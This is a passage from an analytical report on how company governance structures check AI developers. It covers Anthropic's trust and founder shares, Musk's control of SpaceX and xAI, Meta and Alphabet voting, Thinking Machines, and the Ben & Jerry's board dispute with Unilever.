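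Neither press accounts of the prospectus nor *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the design, specifies how many trustees must agree before the trust names or removes a director. If a simple majority is enough, three of five trustees could replace most of the board. If there are only three trustees, as Kingston counted, two could do it. That would be a smaller group than the four founders who, Protos objects, can control the shareholder vote.

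The trust may also have fewer than four reliable votes, even though it controls four seats. According to NDTV Profit, the trust's directors make up a majority of the *authorised* seats, which include empty ones. If the seat that was vacant in September belonged to the trust and is still vacant, the trust has three of the six sitting directors, enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The trustees can fix this by filling the seat.

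Another possible weakness, though harder to judge, is that the trust may not fully control one of its four seats. Thezvi calls that seat "trickier" than the rest, while press reports treat all four alike. If the trustees needed anyone else's agreement to fill it, they would fully control only three of the board's seven seats, and the case that the trust controls the board would be much weaker.

Unlike the trustees, the directors they elect can have a financial stake in Anthropic. Hastings, the lead independent director, has rights to 9,410 shares. A donor-advised fund he set up, whose money must go to charity, said it might buy up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Financial Express also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's shares, and sums like these are unlikely to change either man's view of a dangerous model. Still,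 the trust's independence from investors does not guarantee that the directors it elects are independent of them too.

### Who can now change the trust's powers

The old charter had two tests for changing the trust's rights without its consent. The one that relied on separate votes of preferred shareholders is probably gone, because preferred shares normally turn into common stock when a company lists, and all five classes in the prospectus are common stock.

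The other test required 85% of all the votes outside Class T. Published accounts of the 2026 charter do not mention it, so it is unclear whether it survives. If it does, the founders could not meet it alone. They would need 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of that class. Even if they voted all their own Class A shares, they would need roughly 61% of the Class A stock held by others. Holders of just over 30% of the Class A shares could block them, which would give public shareholders more say over the trust than over anything else at the company.

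Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That fits Business Standard's September report that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues, and it would explain why Anthropic created a class that votes only on special matters. Neither account gives the share of Class E that must agree. Stokel-Walker reports more generally that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

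If thezvi's reading is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to staff, and investors can no longer weaken the trust with their votes alone. This would address much of Stein-Perlman's earlier worry about a few large investors, but it would leave the trust more exposed to the people who run the company.

The way Anthropic distributes Class E votes makes the staff a somewhat better check than they might have been. Employees who have pledged much of their stock to charity have less personal wealth that depends on the share price, which reduces the problem of amoral drift. However, the largest pledges probably come from early employees, who had the most stock to give and have worked with the founders longest. They may be less likely to abandon the mission for money, but also less likely to side with trustees against the founders.

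It is unclear how an override would work in law, because the trust could block a charter amendment through either its directors or its Class T vote. An override would therefore have to use a power already in the charter or the trust agreement, such as a right for founders and employees to replace the trustees or end their control of Class T.

The terms of the override matter more than the 50.1% Class F share. That share alone is not enough to take the trust's four seats, but a separate right to change the trust could give the founders the whole board.

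### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to Business Standard, founder control lasts as long as at least three of the seven founders keep a minimum number of shares. The report did not give the minimum. It was based on people familiar with the plan and came out before the public filing.

As founders left, power would become more concentrated in those who remained. Directing the Class F share takes four votes when there are seven members, three when there are five, and two when there are three. The share carries 50.1% of the vote in each case, so two people could in principle outvote all the other shareholders combined. An even number of founders would also make ties more likely, and in a tie the Class A votes would decide.

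The founders' promises to charity could affect how long their control lasts. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder who did so would keep about 48 million of roughly 240 million shares. If the minimum is higher than that and donated shares do not count towards it, keeping the pledge would end the founders' control. But donated shares might count, since Dario Amodei already has irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds.

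KSL reports that once the Class F share ends, Anthropic's board becomes staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, and most large American companies have since switched to electing every director each year.

Staggered board terms add little protection against a takeover as long as the trust elects four directors. A buyer who acquired every Class A share could win at most three seats, whether that took one year or three. If the trust lost its powers, staggered terms would be the main obstacle to a quick takeover of the board.

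A staggered board could even limit the trustees' power, because by default shareholders can remove its directors only for cause. The trust's power to dismiss its directors at will would survive only if the charter preserves it. Without that power, the trustees would have to wait for a director's term to end before replacing one who ignored their concerns about safety. This limit would apply even if the trust came to run Anthropic once enough founders had gone, as thezvi expects.

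#### If someone else holds the Class T share

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit terms even if the share's new holder had no commitment to the mission.

This is a weak safeguard. It constrains the directors, but the new holder would choose a majority of them. The duty to balance profit against the public benefit is so loose that a new holder who cared mainly about revenue could elect four directors who sincerely believed faster releases were good for humanity.

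The founders would be a stronger obstacle while the Class F share exists, since they could refuse to approve charter changes and would still elect three directors. If that share had ended too, the staggered board would still delay the new holder. Replacing all four Class T directors would take three annual elections, because their seats are spread across all three groups and directors can be removed only for cause.

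### An exemption that the trust makes possible

UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. According to Legal 500, the founder share also plays a role, since Anthropic issued it immediately before the offering so that the controlled-company exemptions would apply from the moment of listing. If the exemptions rest on the trust rather than the founder share, Anthropic can keep using them after the founders have left.

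Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. Anthropic is using an exemption from this rule to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She chairs the board and, as the company's president, could not count as independent. A trust meant to make the board more independent of management therefore lets a manager help choose board candidates.

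The makeup of the nominating committee probably has only a modest practical effect, because the trustees elect four directors and the founders' votes settle the other three seats whatever the committee recommends. But candidates rarely come to a vote unless a committee puts them forward, and trustees with limited time may rely on the company's suggestions. A committee without an Amodei on it would be better placed to find directors willing to challenge Dario Amodei.

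### The case for founders as stewards

Anthropic argues in the prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, and some have known one another for more than a decade. The company also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, which makes it harder for them to complain later that they were misled about its priorities.

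Dividing the vote among seven founders does reduce the risk of one person controlling the company. Elon Musk alone holds most of the votes at SpaceX, whereas Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. Some of them run technical work and would learn from it whether a model was dangerous. Olah leads research into how models work internally, and Kaplan is the chief science officer.

Anthropic also told investors that the structure would make unwanted mergers, takeover offers and attempts to remove directors more difficult, according to UA.News. This is a less convincing reason for the founders' Class F share, because the trust's four seats already stopped a buyer from gaining control of the board by buying shares on the stock market. The Class F share adds a second barrier in case the trustees favor a sale or lose their powers, but its more immediate effect is to give the founders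 three seats that Class A shareholders would otherwise have filled.

Critics who speak for investors object to that loss. Protos argues that public shareholders have to trust the founders' stewardship because they cannot change it however they vote. The Straits Times compares Anthropic with companies whose founders ignored shareholders and suffered for it. Meta, for example, resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on that subject. The outside shareholders in that case were asking for more caution, so insulating founders from investors is not always good for safety.

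Legal 500 answers the complaint about fairness by pointing out that Anthropic created the founder share before it sold any stock to the public, so buyers knew the terms and could pay less for their shares. By contrast, the founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to add similar control seven years after listing and ended up in court. This is a good defence of the bargain with investors, but it doesn't cover people outside the company, who did not agree to the terms and could suffer most from an accident.

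The other criticism is that founder votes weaken the trust. Thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, but also describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, so the founders' power over it is less clearly a loss. If the founders understand the dangers better than the trustees do, a structure that always favored the trustees might produce worse decisions.

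Thezvi is not reassured about the founders either, and finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document heavily edited by lawyers, so its tone is limited evidence of what the founders would do. Their shareholdings are better evidence of their incentives. The Class F share carries no economic rights, but each founder also owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, so a long pause in releasing models could cost each of them a fortune, while the trustees would lose nothing.

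Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. His point about character also applies to Founder LLC, because Anthropic's case for the founders rests on who these seven people are, and the rules would give them the same power if they changed their minds.

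### A dispute over the chief executive

Suppose the trust's four directors want to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and at least four founders, including him, want to keep him. If the board votes four to three to dismiss him, he loses the job unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws set a higher threshold. The founders' 50.1% does not count in a board vote.

The founders cannot reverse the result by replacing directors. Only the trust can remove the four who voted for dismissal, and the founders' side already holds the other three seats. If the trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, as NDTV Profit describes it, enlarging the board would not help the founders either, because the trust would keep its majority.

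A change to the bylaws would be more dangerous to the trust. If the founders adopted a rule before the dispute that dismissing the chief executive took five votes out of seven, their three directors could block a dismissal. Anthropic's charter may forbid such a rule or require two thirds of the shareholders' votes to change the bylaws. If it requires two thirds, the founders would need the votes of about one in seven of the Class A shares held by others, which a popular chief executive might not find hard to get. The trust's directors might be able to repeal the rule if the charter lets the board amend the bylaws.

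Timing favors the trust because a board can meet within days, while Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting. Unless the founders could act by written consent, they would probably have to respond to a dismissal that had already happened.

They might then turn to the employees. If thezvi is right that the two groups can overrule the trust, they could change who controls its four seats, and a new board could rehire Amodei. This would give Anthropic's staff a legal route to the outcome that OpenAI's staff achieved in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could also make the same threat, and the people with 50.1% of the votes include the company's chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect.

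The trust can therefore dismiss a chief executive but may not be able to make the dismissal last. The dismissal would be most likely to last if the trust gave a public explanation that persuaded employees, which the OpenAI board never did, and if a few founders supported it. If four of the seven founders accepted the decision, Amodei's allies could not use the Class F share.

Whether that outcome would be good for safety depends on the reason for the dispute. If Amodei were rushing out a model that had failed its safety tests, the critics of founder control would be right, because the founders would be protecting a colleague and their own wealth against directors who were doing what Anthropic created the trust to do.

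But the trust's directors might want to dismiss him for holding back a profitable model. Given their business backgrounds, they might think the danger remote and the delay ruinous. The founders' votes would then support the more cautious side, as Anthropic predicts in its argument for stewardship. The rules and the public shareholders' position are the same in both versions. Those shareholders would have no vote on the dismissal, and could affect a later shareholder vote only if the founders split and neither side had a majority, or if the founders needed their help to reach a higher threshold.

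## Founders with majority votes: SpaceX and xAI, Meta, and Alphabet

One or two founders hold most of the votes at each of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, so they choose the directors. Anthropic's founders share power with a trust that elects most of the board, but these three companies have no comparable body, and no outside group has a formal right to overrule their founders for the sake of safety.

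### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. It bought xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes two classes of voting shares. Class A, which the public bought, carries one vote per share, and Class B carries ten. Elon Musk, who is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, holds more than 90% of Class B.

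The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more. (A higher figure of 84.4%, also in the prospectus, counts options that Musk had not yet exercised.)

His share of the equity is much smaller, at about 46% by the prospectus's share counts if every share he can vote is included. That figure includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which become fully his only if he and the company meet certain conditions, including performance targets. Without them, he owns about 40%. Everyone else owns more than half of SpaceX but casts less than 18% of the votes.

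Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, but Musk has enough votes to fill those too. He can also remove any director without cause. Because the charter allows shareholders to act by written consent, he could replace all the other directors by signing a document.

Allegro's board could dismiss Klaassen even though he held most of the votes, but SpaceX's directors can't do the same to Musk. Under SpaceX's charter, he can lose his board seat, the chair or the chief executive's job only with the approval of a majority of the Class B votes. He would remain chief executive even if all seven other directors wanted him gone. Before the listing, a group of fund overseers complained in a letter that he could be fired only if he voted against himself, according to Fortune (2026). Their figures,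 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity, were slightly different, but the objection still applies.

#### How little stock Musk needs

Selling shares would weaken Musk's control very slowly. A Class B share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Musk can elect most of the board and veto his own removal as long as he holds more Class B shares than the roughly 477 million that other people hold, which is about 3.6% of all SpaceX's shares. He would need about 12% of all shares, if he held only Class B shares, to keep a majority of all the votes and so fill the remaining seats as well.

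Musk might keep control even if he sold every share he fully owns, because he can already vote his 1.3 billion restricted shares, which are all Class B. If the other Class B holders kept their stock, the restricted shares would then carry about 73% of the Class B votes. Under the terms of the award, he might forfeit those shares in some circumstances, such as leaving the company, but nobody could make him leave without his own votes.

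SpaceX also warns investors that if Musk sold enough Class B stock, another holder or group could gain a majority of that class and take control of the board. Buyers of Class A shares would have no say in who took control. The charter lets Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members or certain trusts, including for estate planning, so Musk's heirs could inherit his control.

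#### The other directors

SpaceX is a controlled company and intends to use some of the exemptions this allows. It does not expect its compensation and nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors.

Some directors also do business with the AI division. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, founded and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements worth about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. A director in this position would have a reason to hesitate before voting for anything that reduced xAI's need for computing power, such as a long pause in training new models. The audit committee will review new deals of this kind, and members with an interest in a deal must stay out of the decision. However, that policy covers only contracts,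 so it would not require Gracias to stay out of a vote on whether to release a model.

Musk can also move work to companies that SpaceX's board does not control. SpaceX's charter lets him own competing businesses and does not oblige him to offer SpaceX every opportunity he finds. Even if the directors imposed a safety rule he disliked, he could pursue the same project at another of his companies.

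### What Texas law adds

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies make it much harder for shareholders to sue or to put proposals to a vote. SpaceX adopted both restrictions in its bylaws.

Shareholders must together own 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135, to sue directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can sue over the balance between profit and mission with $2 million of stock. Of the holders named in the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and Gracias's funds own 3% on their own, so other large investors would have to combine their shares to sue.

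Shareholders who met that threshold would still find it hard to win. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. The shareholders would have to overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessness about a dangerous model would probably not be enough. SpaceX's bylaws also require most disputes to be heard in a Texas business court without a jury, and they forbid class actions.

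SpaceX warns that shareholders who submit proposals must meet the same 3% threshold and have held their stock for at least six months. (Elsewhere the prospectus says the statute accepts either 3% or $1 million of stock, and the $1 million option would be a far lower bar.) The proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since all shareholders except Musk together hold less than 18%, anyone who wanted a vote on a matter such as Grok's safety testing would have to ask Musk for his support. These rules do not apply to director nominations, but Musk also decides those elections.

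Courts may strike down some of these rules. SpaceX expects someone to challenge the rule on proposals eventually, and acknowledges that its attempt to keep federal securities claims out of federal court is untested. But a federal judge has upheld a similar ownership threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company. Even if SpaceX lost on every point, shareholders would only regain rights to sue and to put proposals to a vote, and Musk could still win those votes alone.

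### xAI's abandoned benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation (Peterson, *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*). Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on it (The Decoder, *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*).

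xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI. It made no announcement, and the change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC found it in Nevada's public records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. xAI's own lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation a year after it had stopped being one. It did not restore the status when it bought Musk's social network X in March 2025. Its present owner, SpaceX, is an ordinary Texas corporation.

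Benefit status had never given anyone outside xAI a vote, so losing it did not change who controlled the company. The more useful part of that status was the yearly assessment and report, which would have given outsiders some regular evidence of whether xAI was keeping its promises. The episode also shows how weak a founder's public commitment can be when nobody else can enforce it or has the right to be told that it has ended.

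xAI's merger with SpaceX left Musk in charge of xAI. SpaceX's accounts treat the two companies as having been under common control. *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), a post on the directors' liability blog The D&O Diary, notes that Musk was the majority shareholder of both new Nevada entities set up for the deal, and that Nevada law is comparatively friendly to management. When one person controls both sides of a merger, other shareholders depend on independent directors for fair terms. Those directors would also have been the natural people to ask whether xAI's safety work would survive the merger.

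### Meta's votes with and without Zuckerberg

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held 99.8% of the Class B shares in April 2026, according to the proxy statement the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting (Meta, 2026). That gave him 60.8% of all the votes, although he held only about 13.5% of the shares.

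SpaceX's charter reserves some board seats for Class B, but Meta's two classes vote together on all the directors, so Zuckerberg's majority is enough to elect the whole board. All the other directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and only independent directors sit on the board's committees, but Zuckerberg has the votes to replace any of them.

Two of the proposals at Meta's annual meeting on May 27, 2026 concerned AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, wanted a yearly report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to develop AI, including the risks to public welfare. The other proposal was for an assessment of how Meta's AI chatbots affect data protection. The board opposed both, arguing that Meta already had a process for reviewing such risks and that a committee of directors oversaw it.

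Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official count for the data proposal as 503.7 million votes in favor and 4,446.9 million against, or 10.2% support. Zuckerberg's shares carried 3,418.9 million votes. Subtracting them from the votes against would leave 1,028.1 million and raise support to 32.9%. *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate governance newsletter, made the same calculation for every proposal.

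Meta doesn't publish how Zuckerberg voted, but he almost certainly voted against the data proposal. He had more than six times as many votes as the proposal received, and there were far too few abstentions to account for his votes. The same reasoning applies to the other proposals.

In the table's third calculation, Zuckerberg votes the same way but each of his shares carries one vote. This is a fairer test of the supervoting shares' effect, because under equal voting he would still be one of Meta's largest shareholders. The percentages exclude abstentions.

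| Proposal | Official support | Without Zuckerberg | With one vote per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Publish results by class of shares | 20.1% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% | 71.4% |
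| Move to equal votes for all shares | 26.5% | 85.2% | 69.7% |

Zuckerberg's votes decided the last three results, although the two AI proposals would have failed anyway. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power over Zuckerberg, but most did not want the reports on AI or child safety that activists had asked for. This may partly reflect the wording of the proposals or who made them, and a large investor can press a company in private while voting with the board in public. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that Zuckerberg's supervoting shares are the only obstacle to a more cautious approach to AI at Meta.

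The outside shareholders could not have won. They cast about 31% of the votes for and against the data proposal, so it would have lost by more than two to one even if they had all supported it. Even if it had passed, the board could have declined it, because it was only a request. Under Delaware's default rules, Zuckerberg could also use his Class B majority to veto the charter amendment for equal voting.

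Zuckerberg's votes raised the official support for one director, John Elkann, from 44.6% to 82.7%. Elkann had attended between 70% and 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which may explain some of the opposition. He would have kept his seat without Zuckerberg's votes, because he ran unopposed under Delaware's default plurality rule. But a result below half puts public pressure on a board to find someone else.

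### Alphabet and DeepMind's attempt to leave its control

Alphabet, which owns Google, has three classes of shares. Class A carries one vote per share, Class B ten and Class C none. The company can use Class C shares to pay staff and buy other businesses without reducing the founders' voting power. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes, mostly through Class B, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

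This makes Alphabet's results easy to misread. Suppose the founders cast 51% of the votes and both oppose a proposal on AI, which wins 20% overall. The proposal has then won about 41% of the votes cast by everyone else. Even with unanimous outside support, it would reach only 49% and fail.

Alphabet also differs from Meta and SpaceX because its controlling founders no longer run it. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019, leaving Sundar Pichai in charge, but remain on the board. They therefore have no management decisions of their own to defend. If Pichai were careless about safety, they could replace the directors and, through them, Pichai, but nobody could remove Page and Brin in the same way.

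The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried to create an outside check on Google. The founders, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, worried about the dangers of very powerful AI. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the board's members. DeepMind was now a subsidiary, so Google could choose its directors, and the founders spent years negotiating for more independence.

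The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought a separate legal structure, of a kind used by nonprofits, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. One idea was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders. A separate board would have overseen DeepMind, while Google would have continued to fund its research and use the results.

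DeepMind told its staff in the spring of 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A group made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis.

Google had little reason to give DeepMind's founders what they asked for, because they had already sold their shares and DeepMind needed Google's money and computers. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote plans for a trust into their first funding round, when they could still choose which investors to accept. DeepMind's failure suggests that a safety body is much easier to create before a company has an owner. Even if Google had agreed to the separate board, it might not have worked. If Google had kept paying for everything, it could have pressured that board much as Microsoft and the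 employees pressured OpenAI's.

### Thinking Machines Lab: a majority inside the boardroom

Mira Murati, whom OpenAI's directors briefly made interim chief executive in 2023, founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Press reports that year described an unusual rule that gave her board vote a weight equal to the number of other directors plus one.

If the board has *k* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *k* + 1 votes out of 2*k* + 1. With four other directors, she has five votes out of nine. If investors gained two more seats, she would have seven out of thirteen. Her share gets closer to one half as the board grows, but she keeps a majority however many directors are added.

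Delaware law allows this if the charter provides for it. When directors have unequal votes, the law also measures a quorum in votes, so Murati could, by default, make up a quorum on her own. The other directors therefore could not stop a Delaware company's decision by staying away from a meeting.

Supervoting shares count when shareholders elect or remove directors, but give their owner no extra weight when the directors vote. If Zuckerberg lost a vote on Meta's board, he would have to replace the directors to get his way. That would take time and happen in public, and the board's decision would stand until he did it. Murati would not lose a board vote, because her vote as a director outweighs the others'. If Klaassen had held a vote like hers at Allegro, the board could not have dismissed him, and if Altman had held one at OpenAI, he would have outvoted the four directors who removed him.

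But a weighted vote belongs to a board seat, so shareholders who can remove Murati as a director can end it. Musk does not need one at SpaceX, because the directors cannot dismiss him and he can dismiss them. Directors must also vote in the company's interests, while shareholders are much freer to vote in their own. A court could examine Murati's use of the weighted vote more closely than a shareholder's vote, particularly if she had a personal stake in the matter.

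It is unclear whether the arrangement still holds, because Thinking Machines is a private company that has not published its charter, and investors in a later funding round might have asked for different terms. Murati's weighted vote lets her settle any question on the board's agenda, but she still faces pressure from people leaving the company. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

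### Whether founders make safer decisions

The argument for founder control is that it protects a cautious company from investor pressure. If the chief executive of an ordinary company wanted to hold back a profitable model for a year because its safety tests were worrying, shareholders who disagreed could elect directors who would appoint someone else. Musk or Zuckerberg could hold the model back whatever happened to the share price. Meta's board argues more generally that the company's share structure lets managers concentrate on the long term. Anthropic's founders make a similar case for their Class F share.

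This works only if the founder is more cautious than the market, because founder control protects a decision to speed up just as well as a decision to wait. Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 after investors became alarmed by its spending on AI, according to the shareholder that proposed equal voting. The investors were worried about their money, not safety, but they were pushing Meta to build AI more slowly, and Zuckerberg's votes meant he did not have to listen.

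Founders also have the financial incentives that worry people about investors. At the offering price, Musk's restricted shares alone were worth about $176 billion, and whether he keeps them depends partly on the company's performance. A founder with that much at stake might be patient about profit, since one weak quarter would matter little to him, but he would still have a very strong financial reason to want the company to succeed.

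Critics of founder control usually object that shareholders can't correct a founder who gets it wrong. The votes at Meta suggest that shareholders might not have tried even if they could. Outside shareholders cast two thirds of their votes against the report on AI data and almost nine tenths against the one on child safety. Ordinary shareholders would be a more useful check on a founder who was wasting their money than on one who was putting strangers at risk.

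The loss of the directors' power seems more serious. Directors receive information that shareholders never see, and can act within days. In 2023, OpenAI's directors thought they could not trust the chief executive and had the power to remove him, although the removal did not last. If SpaceX's directors came to the same conclusion about Musk, they could not vote to remove him. They could argue with him, resign or warn the public. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and regulators could step in. Any of these might work, but each depends on someone being willing and able to act in time outside the formal rules.

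Founder control therefore makes safety depend heavily on one person's judgment staying sound. Musk warned about the dangers of AI long before he founded xAI, but the company still dropped its benefit corporation status within about a year of its founding. A founder may also die or pass the votes to relatives who know much less about the technology.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American funds, recommends that companies phase out unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. If Meta had done so after listing in 2012, Zuckerberg would have lost his majority by 2019. That would have made him answerable to other shareholders, but given how they voted in 2026, it might have done little for AI safety. Letting the board dismiss the founder would help more, provided he could not replace the directors first. DeepMind's founders sought something closer to this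 when they asked for a board that Google did not control.

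## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board against its owner

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the Vermont ice cream company, known for its progressive politics, got the kind of separate board that DeepMind's founders wanted from Google but never received. The arrangement lasted about two decades without an open fight, then broke down over sales in Israeli settlements. By late January 2026 every independent director had gone.

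### What Unilever gave up and what it kept

Unilever (2000) announced it would buy Ben & Jerry's for $43.60 a share, or $326 million. As sole shareholder through its subsidiary Conopco, Unilever could normally have replaced the whole board at will, but it promised not to in order to win the deal. The merger agreement, an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), fixed the board at 11 seats.

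| Seats | Who chose the directors | When Unilever could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in Class I (independent) | The Class I directors themselves | Only if a majority of Class I asked in writing |
| Two in Class M | Meadowbrook Lane, an outside company, and later the Class M directors | Only if a majority of Class M asked in writing |
| One in Class U | Unilever | At any time |
| The chief executive | Unilever | After ending the chief executive's employment |

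Directors served one-year terms, and Unilever had to elect the candidates each class put forward. Six votes made a majority, so the seven Class I directors could outvote the rest of the board. Fried and Reiter, relying on the company's later articles of incorporation, count nine Class I seats and two for Unilever. The two Class M seats probably account for the difference.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. A majority of directors could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's essential integrity. They also decided how to divide the company's charitable giving.

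Unilever kept control of finances, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. It made the final decision on the annual business plan. It also appointed and dismissed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff, though it first had to consult a committee of two directors in good faith.

The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's held no shares and depended on Unilever to vote its shares as it had promised. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds the shares that elect OpenAI's directors.

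For years this arrangement seemed to work. According to the board, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, the directors objected that this would harm the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but the public heard little about it.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included land that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. This was hard to do without leaving Israel altogether, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

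On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced on its website that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had insisted on those words against the wishes of the board, which could refuse a licence but did not control what the company posted. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

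More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares, and the total was almost $1 billion, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Zinger sued both Unilever and Ben & Jerry's.

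Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories. He could use the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, but not the English trademarks. Because he now owned the business, the board could no longer end his rights by refusing to renew a license.

On July 1 the directors voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed, according to Fortune (2022). The deal with Zinger had already closed. The two sides settled in December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unless it reasonably objected to them. The following year it promised $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to support Palestinian almond farmers.

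The conflict resumed when Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose. In March 2024 an arbitrator found that decision reasonable. In November the board sued again, saying that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza. It later added complaints about a blocked post that mentioned Donald Trump and about the departure of Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever.

The directors' side alleges, in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him if the directors did not change. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). No court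 has tested the allegation. The agreement would have made such a threat effective, because Unilever could dismiss the person who carried out the directors' decisions, though not the directors themselves.

Unilever had meanwhile decided to spin off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. It completed the spin-off on December 6, 2025, and kept just under 20% of the shares. Fried and Reiter think Unilever may have separated the business partly to protect itself from the Ben & Jerry's board.

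### Removal by bylaw

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws within ten days of the spin-off. A new rule limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This made Mittal ineligible immediately, and two others, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, had to leave by the end of the year. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

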